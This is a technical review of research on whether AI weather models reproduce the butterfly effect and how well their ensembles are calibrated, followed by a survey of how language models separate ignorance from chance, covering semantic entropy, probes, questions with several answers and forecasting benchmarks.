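In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast. All six learned from *analyses*, which reconstruct the weather on a grid by combining observations with a physics model. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that computes large-scale winds from physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. For comparison, Selz and Craig ran ICON, a conventional physics model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, at grid spacings from 2.5 to 80 km.

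Each model made five forecasts from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America. The differences had the same pattern as the errors that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) estimates in its own starting data, but Selz and Craig cut them to 0.1% of their usual size. GenCast normally adds random noise of its own, so they gave all five of its forecasts the same noise. They measured how far the forecasts diverged by the *difference kinetic energy*,

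DKE = var(u) + var(v),

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds at a height of about 9 km, and the variance is taken across the five forecasts.

Researchers tested AI weather models for six signs of the butterfly effect. The runs fell into two groups, and which group a model was in sometimes depended on the processor. The first group contained Pangu-Weather and Aurora, along with FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when they ran on an ordinary processor (CPU). The second contained GraphCast on either kind of processor, and GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which these models normally run.

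| Sign of the butterfly effect | Physics model | First AI group | Second AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in the first 12 hours | Yes; about 100,000-fold on the finest grid | No; sometimes a slight fall | Yes, but often weak |
| Growth where rain is falling | Yes | No | No; scattered noise |
| Pattern unlike the spread of today's ensemble forecasts | Yes; correlation about 0.2 | No; correlation above 0.5 | Varies with the noise |
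| Growth first at the smallest scales | Yes | No; straight to larger scales | Partly |
| Growth mainly through air flowing out of storms | Yes; more than 50% | No; 30–40% | No; less than 50% |
| A limit as the initial error shrinks | 12–13 days | None | About 15–17 days in the clearest cases |

Selz and Craig found the limits in the last row by running the models for 45 days from ten sizes of initial error, between 100% and 0.1% of today's. They counted a forecast as useful until its DKE reached a quarter of the level at which DKE stops growing. In ICON, reducing the initial error steadily lengthened the useful forecast until the error was about 10% of today's. Below that, each reduction added less time than the one before. In the first AI group, every reduction kept adding the same amount of time, as in ordinary chaos. These models behave as if better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely,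 and as if chance were a gap that more data would close.

The second group's limit came from rounding. These models calculate with fewer digits on a GPU, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny initial differences Selz and Craig introduced. If rounding adds an error of size r, the effective initial error can't fall much below r, and the horizon stops growing at about τ log₂(E / r) however small e₀ becomes. When Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM to a CPU, the fast early error growth disappeared entirely. For GraphCast, the move reduced the DKE about fivefold and lengthened the limit from about 15 days to 17. That fits the formula, since at roughly one doubling a day, a fivefold smaller error takes 2.3 days longer to reach the same size.

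If an investigator had checked only for a limit of about two weeks, GraphCast would have passed, and NeuralGCM would have passed on one chip and failed on another. Checking the other five signs prevented that mistake because it tested how the errors grow as well as when the forecast fails.

The comparison has weaknesses. All the runs start from a single date. The 2.5 km version of ICON needed too much computing power to run for 45 days, so the limit of 12 to 13 days comes from coarser versions that represent thunderstorms with approximate formulas. ICON is also a model, so a disagreement with it isn't necessarily an error.

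Selz and Craig kept GenCast's noise fixed, but newer systems rely on noise to produce a range of forecasts. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) let the noise vary in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. They ran or downloaded 50 forecasts each from GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS (ECMWF's AI ensemble) and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, all starting on the same June day, and compared them with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four AI systems, the differences between forecasts moved from smaller to larger scales over five days, as they should. At the largest scales, the systems that began with too little spread caught up with IFS-ENS within about 12 hours.

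Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI systems struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales, but their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At wavelengths of about 400 km, NeuralGCM's spread began at less than a tenth of IFS-ENS's and did not grow to the expected level. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS began with about as much small-scale spread as IFS-ENS, whose small-scale errors had already stopped growing, so their spread had no room to grow rapidly.

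A second test separated the systems differently. In IFS-ENS, the wind's energy fell at small scales and rose at very large scales over the five days. NeuralGCM roughly reproduced this pattern, but GenCast and AIFS-ENS built up energy at small scales. Chen and colleagues suspect that this buildup comes from the noise these two systems use, which is unrelated from one grid point to the next.

### Why the butterfly effect is missing

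Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training data, because models with very different designs all failed. The analyses used for training contain errors a thousand times larger than the differences in their test. A forecaster whose thermometers are accurate only to one degree has no reason to change a forecast because of a thousandth of a degree, and neither does a well-trained network. Palmer adds that errors in the analyses are already close to their maximum at small scales, so the training data contain no examples of a small error growing. Both accounts imply that the models learned correctly from the data they had, and that the test uses conditions those data didn't include.

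Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but for a different reason. The data leave out small, fast motions and some variables altogether, and networks often learn to predict 6 or 24 hours ahead in a single step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this *coarse-graining* and argue that it explains both why AI models miss the butterfly effect and why their forecasts are surprisingly accurate.

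The researchers tested the idea on an artificial system that Lorenz introduced in 1996. It has 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small eddies. The researchers trained 12 networks of identical design. Half got only the slow variables and half got all 264. The time step was 1, 5 or 10 times that of the program that generated the data. For each combination of inputs and time step, one network predicted forwards in time and another backwards.

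The forecasting network with the coarsest data was accurate and had no butterfly effect. The network with complete data amplified small errors rapidly, much as the true system does. Its forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error of the coarse network's, even though its extra information gives it a lower error floor. Every network makes small mistakes at each step, and in the complete system those mistakes spread quickly from the fast variables to the slow ones. The coarse network learns the average effect of the fast variables without representing them, and errors in its slow variables grow about eight times more slowly than in the true system.

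The backward networks support this account. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences in the atmosphere, so they should grow explosively in reversed time, and an ordinary simulation run backwards soon becomes unstable. Yet a network trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, made useful predictions for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards. Predictions count as useful here while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average stays above 0.6. The network had evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. In the 1996 system, backward prediction also failed once the training data were complete.

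Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested a real weather model, Pangu-Weather, using its four published versions, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. Forecasters normally combine them and take the longest steps possible. Run alone, the 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. With the 1-hour version, the useful range fell to 2.0 days, and small initial errors grew almost as fast as in ICON. The team used a consistent precision and confirmed that identical starting states gave identical forecasts, so rounding wasn't the cause this time.

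The researchers don't claim that the 1-hour version has the true butterfly effect. Its errors didn't grow mainly where rain was falling, and it produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains. Part of the error growth came from the model becoming unstable near the poles.

The drop from 9.3 to 2.0 days may also have a simpler cause. Each step adds some error, and the 1-hour version needs 48 steps to forecast two days ahead, while the 24-hour version needs two. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, trained a simple network on ERA5 and found that jumping straight to the target time beat repeated one-hour steps. The artificial system partly separates the two explanations. Networks without the fast variables still had no butterfly effect when they took the shortest steps, so many steps alone don't create one. In Pangu-Weather only the step length varied,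 and nobody can yet tell how much of the lost range comes from each cause.

The experiments weaken two other explanations for the missing butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no butterfly effect in networks trained on simulated climates, where the data contain no observation errors, so errors in the analyses can't be the only cause. The networks with complete data amplified small errors strongly even though they were also trained on squared error, which some researchers had blamed because it favours smooth, averaged forecasts.

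### A longer limit or a fit to the model?

Vonich and Hakim found starting states that lead to accurate forecasts a month ahead, so they think the physics models may be wrong about the limit of predictability. If they are, the missing butterfly effect would not be a fault in the AI models.

They used a small version of GraphCast with a grid spacing of one degree, about 110 km at the equator. They began with the ERA5 weather at a given time, made a forecast and compared it with what ERA5 recorded afterwards. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how the error would respond to a change in every number in the starting state. They then adjusted the state a little to reduce the error,

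new state = old state − η × (gradient of the error),

where η sets the size of the step, and repeated this many times. They first fitted two days of weather and then extended the window by three days at a time.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. When they fitted 14 days of weather, the average squared error at day ten was 86% lower than in the ordinary forecasts, and it was at least 77% lower in every case. In 61 of the cases, they fitted 32 days of weather at higher numerical precision. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the 0.6 standard and measurably better than the ordinary ones until day 33.

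Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should have produced an accurate forecast of the real atmosphere beyond that point. They infer that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

The fitting used the outcome, which can be misleading, as a simple chaotic process shows. The process starts with a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole part. Before each doubling, the number counts as heads if it is at least ½ and tails if it is less. For any record of 30 fair coin tosses, some starting number reproduces the entire record, because its binary digits can be the tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Finding that number afterwards is no evidence that anyone could have predicted the coin. Each extra toss also requires one more digit, much as longer fits with GraphCast needed ever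 finer adjustments and eventually higher precision.

All 27.5 days of useful forecasts fall inside the 32-day window used for the fit. The 14-day fits remained better than ordinary forecasts until nearly day 30, long after their window ended. But a forecast that has followed the real weather closely up to day 14 should stay close for some time afterwards, just as an ordinary forecast started on day 14 would.

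Vonich and Hakim give several reasons to think they found more than a fit:

- The average adjustment was physically sensible. It strengthened the tropical circulation, which other studies suggest is too weak in ERA5, and the adjustments were about as large as the errors that analyses usually contain.
- The starting state has only 1.6% as many numbers as the sequence of weather it had to match.
- Ten times more fitting barely reduced the error further, so GraphCast can't be steered along just any path.
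- Twelve cases with a different record of past weather, MERRA-2, gave similar results.

The third reason is the strongest, because it points to a real difference from the coin example. The 1.6% is less reassuring, because it still amounts to about ten million adjustable numbers. The weather data they were adjusted to match also contain far fewer independent facts than their size suggests, since neighbouring places and successive hours have similar weather. The check with MERRA-2 used different data, but it still used GraphCast and knowledge of the outcome.

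A better check is to give the adjusted starting states to another model. At day four, they reduced the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, which was Pangu-Weather's largest average gain. Some of the shortfall arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two time steps that GraphCast starts from, omits some of GraphCast's variables and uses a finer grid. But Vonich and Hakim accept that the adjustments also partly compensate for GraphCast's own errors. Even the 21% may overstate the improvement in the starting data, because both models were trained on ERA5 and may share some of its faults.

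The transfer to Pangu-Weather suggests that better starting data would improve forecasts several days ahead, which nobody disputes, but it provides little support for a predictability limit beyond two weeks. Two experiments would be more informative. One, proposed by Vonich and Hakim, would start a physics model from the adjusted states. The other would fit GraphCast to a false future, such as the weather that followed a similar day in another year. If GraphCast could fit the false future for nearly as long as the true one, the 27.5 days would reflect the model's flexibility.

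Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vonich and Hakim define the limit as the time after which no adjustment to the starting state reduces the error. Traditionally, the limit is the time after which forecasts from nearly identical starting states differ as much as randomly chosen states do. Under the first definition, a forecast good for 27.5 days could exist even if no instrument could ever distinguish its starting state from nearby ones.

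The two sides also disagree more about the ultimate limit of predictability than about today's forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) concluded that large-scale errors may often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales. Selz and Craig similarly expect the butterfly effect to dominate only once initial errors fall to about a tenth of their present size.

### Are the ensembles calibrated?

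An AI system may get the ultimate limit of predictability wrong and still give reliable probabilities for next week's weather. Its ensemble needs to spread as fast as the errors in real forecasts grow, and real forecasts currently start with large errors. In Selz and Craig's test, differences between forecasts grew at similar rates in all the AI models and in ICON after the first two days.

The usual check is the *spread–skill ratio*, which divides the ensemble's spread by the typical error of its average forecast. If the forecasts for a city's temperature have a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees and their average is typically wrong by 2 degrees, the ratio is 0.75 and the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a higher ratio means too much spread.

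Recent AI ensembles often have a spread-to-error ratio close to 1 after about a day. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports ratios of only 0.43 to 0.68 at the starting time for a system that works directly from observations. The ratios rose to between 0.91 and 1.10 after one day, and averaged 0.92 to 0.97 over days 1 to 10, depending on the variable. On day 10, the verifying analysis fell outside the ensemble's range in 4.6% to 5.2% of cases, compared with an ideal of 4%. Of the temperatures measured at weather stations, 6% to 8% fell outside the range. The system in *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) also began with too little spread, but its ratio reached about 1 between days 5 and 10 and stayed there until day 15.

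Results for the better-known systems differ between comparisons. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports spread-to-error ratios near 1 for its own model, with slightly too little spread between 24 and 200 hours, and mostly too much spread for GenCast. *U-Cast* (2026) tested forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, and GenCast had the second-best spread among the existing systems, after ArchesWeatherGen.

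*Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) found a wider range of spread–skill ratios, from 0.62 to 1.42 at day ten, for AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and a system called Atlas. The same paper made ensembles by randomly changing the parameters of models that normally give a single forecast. At day ten, one based on GraphCast had a ratio of 3.2 when calculated from spatial means, but only slightly above 1 when calculated point by point. A single spread–skill ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was averaged.

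Calibration checks can't separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. Even a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't show how much of the spread at day ten would disappear with better starting data, the question that Selz and Craig's test addresses.

So far, Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts. They think it could matter in rare cases when small-scale errors spread unusually fast, such as large outbreaks of thunderstorms or tropical cyclones moving into the middle latitudes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise the same concern about probability forecasts several weeks ahead, which depend on errors growing at the right rate for longer.

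An agency deciding whether to pay for better satellites could overestimate the benefit if it relied on Pangu-Weather, because each tenfold cut in the initial error would appear to add the same number of useful forecast days. With ICON, the first tenfold cut would add a similar number, but further cuts would add less and less, with almost nothing to gain beyond day 13.

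## Testing whether language models can tell ignorance from chance

People can ask a language model about anything from capital cities to next week's lottery, so its uncertainty has many sources. It also answers in words, which adds a source that classifiers and weather models don't have.

### Why word probabilities aren't enough

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) compare two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. There is essentially one way to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", so a model that spreads its probability widely lacks a fact. Many words could follow "Vänern is", so even a model that knew everything about the lake would be unsure which one the writer chose.

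Differences in wording add to the spread of a model's answers even when the answers agree on the fact. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If it uses these 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, its answers have an entropy of 1.57 bits, though all three name the same city. Researchers therefore sample many answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy over the groups. This *semantic entropy* is zero in the Paris example.

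Semantic entropy still combines chance and ignorance. The ensemble formulas can't separate the two for a single model, because they measure ignorance by how much several models disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that with only one model, those formulas would class all the remaining uncertainty as chance, even where it comes from missing knowledge.

### Four kinds of question

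A more direct test is to ask the model questions whose source of uncertainty is known, and also ask it whether a search would help.

| Kind of question | Example | Spread of sampled answers | What the model should answer | Would a search help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the model | What is the capital of France? | Narrow | Paris | No need |
| Knowable, but unknown to the model | How warm was Oslo at noon on 3 March 1974? | Wide | That it doesn't know, perhaps with a rough estimate | Yes |
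| Unknowable to anyone now | Which numbers will win next week's lottery? | Wide | That every combination is equally likely | No |
| Open to several right answers | What is one part of the fire triangle? | Wide | Heat, fuel or oxygen | No need |

Semantic entropy separates only the first row from the other three, while the last column separates the Oslo question from the lottery. A model that offers to look up next week's winning numbers is treating chance as ignorance, and one that calls the Oslo temperature unknowable is treating ignorance as chance. A model that can name all three parts of the fire triangle can be sure its answer is right without being able to predict which part it will name.

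The investigator has to check that each question is in the right row. A question belongs in the second row only if the model fails without a search and succeeds with one. Questions that lack a detail, such as the one about the Harry Potter film, do not belong in the fourth row, because the model should ask the user what they mean.

Simple rules can also pass a badly designed test. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports that in three sets of test questions, the word "will" appeared in every unknowable question and in none of the answerable ones, so a program that searched for that word would have scored perfectly. A well-designed test therefore needs answerable questions about the future, such as the date of the next solar eclipse, and unknowable ones about the past, such as how an unrecorded coin toss landed.

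Dividing questions into knowable and unknowable is not enough to test whether a model can tell ignorance from chance. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses 100 questions of each kind, but the unknowable ones include both future events and people who don't exist. A model can pass by declining to answer both sorts, even though a search could show that a person is probably invented but could not reveal how a random future event will turn out.

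### Early evidence from calibration

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The answer to a multiple-choice question with lettered options is a single token, so its wording can't vary. The largest models were well calibrated on these questions, and calibration improved with size.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output, called P(IK) for "I know", to predict what share of the model's own sampled answers would be right. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) could partly predict which mathematics and coding problems the model would solve, though its probabilities for those problems were poorly calibrated. It also rose when the researchers added a relevant document to a trivia question, so it responded to information that filled a gap. But the researchers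 didn't ask the model to predict in advance whether a document would help.

These questions all had right answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model recognises chance. P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone, instead of what this model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data. Each was only slightly better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's.

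Calibration often gets worse in the second stage of training. Developers first *pre-train* a model to predict text, then *post-train* it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the pre-trained model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy, but matched it much less well after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration in their post-trained models. They mostly corrected it by adjusting the *temperature*, a single number that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities.

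Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why pre-training produces calibration. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's sampled answers agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of the majority answer on all such questions would reduce the model's training loss, and training tends to find improvements this simple. But the model can make this correction only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

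That condition implies that calibration should fail when a model reasons step by step, because it often can't foresee its conclusion, and after post-training, which no longer rewards matching the frequencies in text. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. Pre-trained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but post-trained models and models that reasoned first were not. The explanation requires a model to predict only its own answers, so a model could be calibrated this way without representing whether anyone could know the truth.

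In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues tried to isolate ignorance by putting a possible answer into the prompt and asking the question again. A model that has not learned the answer should shift towards the suggestion, while one that has learned one or more right answers should not. The size of the shift would therefore measure ignorance even when a question has several right answers. The method resembles Johnson and colleagues' use of paired outcomes, except that the first answer comes from the model rather than the world.

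### Predicting where a larger model would be confident

Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's predictions as a stand-in. They took tokens on which the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was unsure and gave the same text to versions with about 30 billion and 65 billion parameters. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was nearly certain, and aleatoric if the larger model was also unsure. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to predict the label without access to the larger model.

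The two models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the small model's uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues prevented this by comparing only tokens on which the small model had similar entropy, for example between 2 and 3 bits. They also balanced the two classes by the preceding token.

On new Wikipedia articles, the probe for the 30-billion-parameter model had an *AUC* of 0.94. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The small model's entropy alone had an AUC of 0.54. Without further training, the probe reached 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings. These figures exclude tokens on which the larger model was moderately confident. Including them lowered accuracy in the comparison with the largest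 model from about 85% to 75%.

A second method needs no trained probe. The researchers gave the small model a passage, one of its own guesses for the next token, and then the passage again. They expected the model to copy the guess if it lacked a fact, and to still give probability to other words if many could follow. An artificial task showed that a network can learn to do this. The network copied supplied answers when a question's answer was fixed, and ignored them when the answer was redrawn at random each time. On real text, the method had an AUC of about 0.7 with LLaMA 7B but only about 0.54 with Pythia models, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

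The probe shows that a small model's activations contain information about where a larger model would be confident. But as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, a fact that neither model knows gets the same label as a lottery draw. The Oslo temperature, for example, would probably be labelled as chance. If the larger model is confidently wrong, the small model's uncertainty looks epistemic even when the outcome is random. Much of the uncertainty labelled aleatoric in ordinary text comes from choice of wording, which has little to do with chance in the world.

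The probe may partly have detected that a name or date was coming, since many of the epistemic tokens were dates, names and technical terms. Its success on computer code makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the distinction when it answers. Testing that requires looking at the answers.

### When several answers are right

Most tests of uncertainty in language models use questions with one right answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions with several. They took 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and estimated a probability for each right answer from how often English Wikipedia states it. For the fire triangle, they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives 35%, 36% and 29%. For a question asking for one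 princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. Two other large collections of text gave similar distributions.

With these probabilities, they could calculate the reducible part of the model's expected loss, which is its divergence from the right distribution:

Σ p\* log₂(p\*/p),

where p\* is the right probability of each answer and p is the model's. They treat this divergence as the model's true epistemic uncertainty, and checked whether seven common estimators ranked questions correctly by it.

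Four estimators use the model's answers. They are semantic entropy, the probability of the likeliest answer, a variant called SAR that gives more weight to relevant words and similar answers, and the repeated prompting of Yadkori and colleagues. Two are probes trained to predict the divergence from the model's activations. The last is the mutual information in an ensemble of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The score is the probability of putting two questions in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing. TriviaQA, the comparison set, has one right answer per question. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B before post-training:

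| Estimator | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA (several) | AmbigQA (often several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SAR | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Small neural network as probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Three-model ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

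Tomov and colleagues tested six models, and no estimator scored above 0.65 on MAQA or 0.67 on AmbigQA with any of them. Repeated prompting did little better than the other estimators, although Yadkori and colleagues designed it for questions with several answers. Tomov and colleagues think the method assumes too much about how models react to a misleading prompt, since other research has found that models often respond differently when a prompt contradicts what they learned.

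An example with three possible answers shows the reason for the failure. Suppose the model gives each answer a third of the probability. Its epistemic uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if only one answer is right, and zero if all three are right and equally common. The prediction is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers. When a question has only one right answer, a wide spread always means that the model gives that answer a low probability, which is why semantic entropy does well on TriviaQA.

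Ensembles fail in a similar way. If each of three models predicts a different part of the fire triangle with certainty, their mutual information is at its maximum, but their average prediction is almost exactly right. Tomov and colleagues measure ignorance by the error in the average prediction, so they count almost none here. One could object that the disagreement does reveal ignorance, because each model leaves out two of the answers.

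The problem was worse in larger models. Between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Small models have often learned none of the right answers, and their guesses vary widely, so for them a wide spread still indicates ignorance. Post-trained models gave the same answer almost every time, even when several were right, so the spread of their answers carried little information.

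Under this definition, a model can know every right answer and still count as ignorant. Wikipedia counts measure how often people mention an answer, so oxygen's 29% isn't the chance that oxygen is right. A model that knew all three parts but always said "oxygen" would get about 3.1 bits of epistemic uncertainty, because the calculation gives each missing answer a probability of 1%. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect how models choose among answers they know. The proof doesn't depend on the counts, however. It applies whenever an estimator uses only the prediction and nobody knows how many answers are right.

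The proof doesn't cover probes, because activations can contain more information than the final prediction. The probes' low scores on MAQA are weaker evidence, since each probe was trained on only about 312 questions. Their task was also harder than that of the probes of Ahdritz and colleagues, which only had to predict whether a larger model would be confident.

### Ambiguous questions and step-by-step reasoning

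Some questions have several answers only because they leave something out. Hou and colleagues' method generates clarifications, has the model answer each one, and measures how much the answers differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) object in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the answers also depend on what the model knows. For example, if the question is when the series *The Office* ended, a model that doesn't know when the British version ended might give the American date for both, which would hide the ambiguity. It might also guess differently for two clarifications that mean the same thing, which would suggest an ambiguity that isn't there.

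Nahum and colleagues therefore skip the answers and measure how many distinct interpretations the model generates and how evenly they are spread. Averaged over three benchmarks, the AUC for detecting ambiguous questions rose from 0.61 to 0.63, and the method needed 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Detection improved only slightly, but the estimate was much less correlated with epistemic uncertainty. The method could help a chatbot decide when to ask what the user means. It doesn't apply to the fire triangle question, which is clear and has three right answers.

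Reasoning models' uncertainty changes as they work. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters as they solved school mathematics and logic problems. It calculated two aleatoric measures and one epistemic measure, the gradient norm, at each token, then used summaries of how each changed over the solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. The predictions reached an AUC of 0.81 on mathematics, and 0.80 with only the first 300 tokens. Uncertainty fell faster at first in correct solutions and more evenly in wrong ones. On the logic problems, the AUC varied more, from about 0.5 to 0.8.

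Each of these problems has one right answer, so any uncertainty about it is ignorance. Yet the aleatoric measures, which are labelled as measuring chance, predicted errors slightly better than the epistemic one did. That makes them useful for catching mistakes, but it also means they reflected missing knowledge or faulty reasoning.

Other researchers use uncertainty to decide when a model should search. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately and read the probability of "yes" from several of its layers before it writes anything. If the probability is low, the system looks for documents. The rule makes sense for the trivia, science and mathematics questions they used, which have definite answers. But a model should also say "no" when asked whether it can predict next week's lottery numbers,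 and the rule would then start a useless search.

### Calibration on real forecasts

Forecasting questions test models on events whose outcomes nobody knew when the question was written. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

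*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions set as of 1 July 2026. One question was whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The models could search only material published before that date. Searching improved all eight models' forecasts and lowered the best Brier score from about 0.20 to about 0.17, which is 31% lower than the score from always answering 50%. On 54 questions with a prediction market, the leading models matched the market.

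The improvement from searching is the minimum amount of error that was reducible. The remaining 0.17 isn't a measure of chance, since Wang and colleagues traced some of those errors to poor use of evidence, such as trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%.

Across the eight models, those that read more pages gained more from searching, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without searching, but it read less than one page per question and gained less than average. It may have had less left to learn, or it may have stopped when more reading would still have helped, which would mean it treated ignorance as chance.

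Brier scores from different question sets aren't comparable. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about individual events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a low score alone doesn't show how much a model has learned from a question. On the 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best language model scored 0.095, but a calibrated outside forecast scored 0.076. Combining the two forecasts lowered the score only to 0.073.

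Language models can set probabilities too high or too low. The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) overestimated how likely events were, and events they put at about 50% usually happened less often than that. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave scientific claims probabilities that were too low, and scored worse than if they had always answered 50%. Training that rewarded models with *proper scoring rules*, under which a forecaster does best by stating its real belief, improved calibration in both that study and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026).

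### Forecasts of near coin flips

Aggarwal comes closest to running the four-question test on current models. Aggarwal asked twelve frontier models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search the web for information available up to that day, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question and 54% of the time when also given a panel of technical market indicators.

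In a follow-up experiment, adding a panel made models more likely to answer, whether or not its information was real. They answered 25% of the time without a panel, 38% with a real one and 37% with one made of invented numbers. They could also tell these questions from ones the panel could answer, and declined none of the 864 questions of that second kind. When Aggarwal asked them to judge first whether the outcome could be known, they called it irreducible 90% of the time, and then gave a forecast in only 0.4% of those cases. The models seem able to recognise chance, but many don't check for it unless asked.

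The rise to 54% overstates the error, though. Only 7.5% of the responses with a full panel gave a probability at least 15 points from 50%. Most of the rest amounted to calling the price a near coin flip, which is the right forecast. The headline figure also counts only forecasts, so a low figure could mean that a model declined or that it searched, and only searching would suggest it had mistaken chance for ignorance. The models also differed widely. Four never gave a forecast when shown a panel, and three gave one regardless of the evidence.

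Aggarwal also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then stopped giving forecasts on the original share-price questions and declined unknowable questions in three other subjects. The effect depended on the reply format. When the format left no room to reason before answering, one training run produced a model that gave a probability on all 48 unknowable questions.

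### Why calibration doesn't show which doubts are reducible

Suppose a model forecasts 100 future tosses of a fair coin and the results of 100 past matches between evenly matched teams, and it never learned who won the matches. If it says 50% every time, it is calibrated on both sets and has a Brier score of 0.25 on each, so these forecasts don't show which uncertainty it could reduce by searching. Once it can search, its score on the matches should fall almost to zero, while its score on the coin tosses stays at 0.25.

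A model able to tell ignorance from chance could predict the difference before searching. For each question, an investigator could ask it for the probability of the event and for how much a search would reduce its error, then let it search and compare the predicted reduction with the actual one. A model that predicted a large reduction for the coins would be mistaking chance for ignorance, and predicting none for the matches would be the opposite mistake. The right prediction depends on which actions the model is allowed, since *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that noise from an unreliable tool may disappear if the model can repeat the query.

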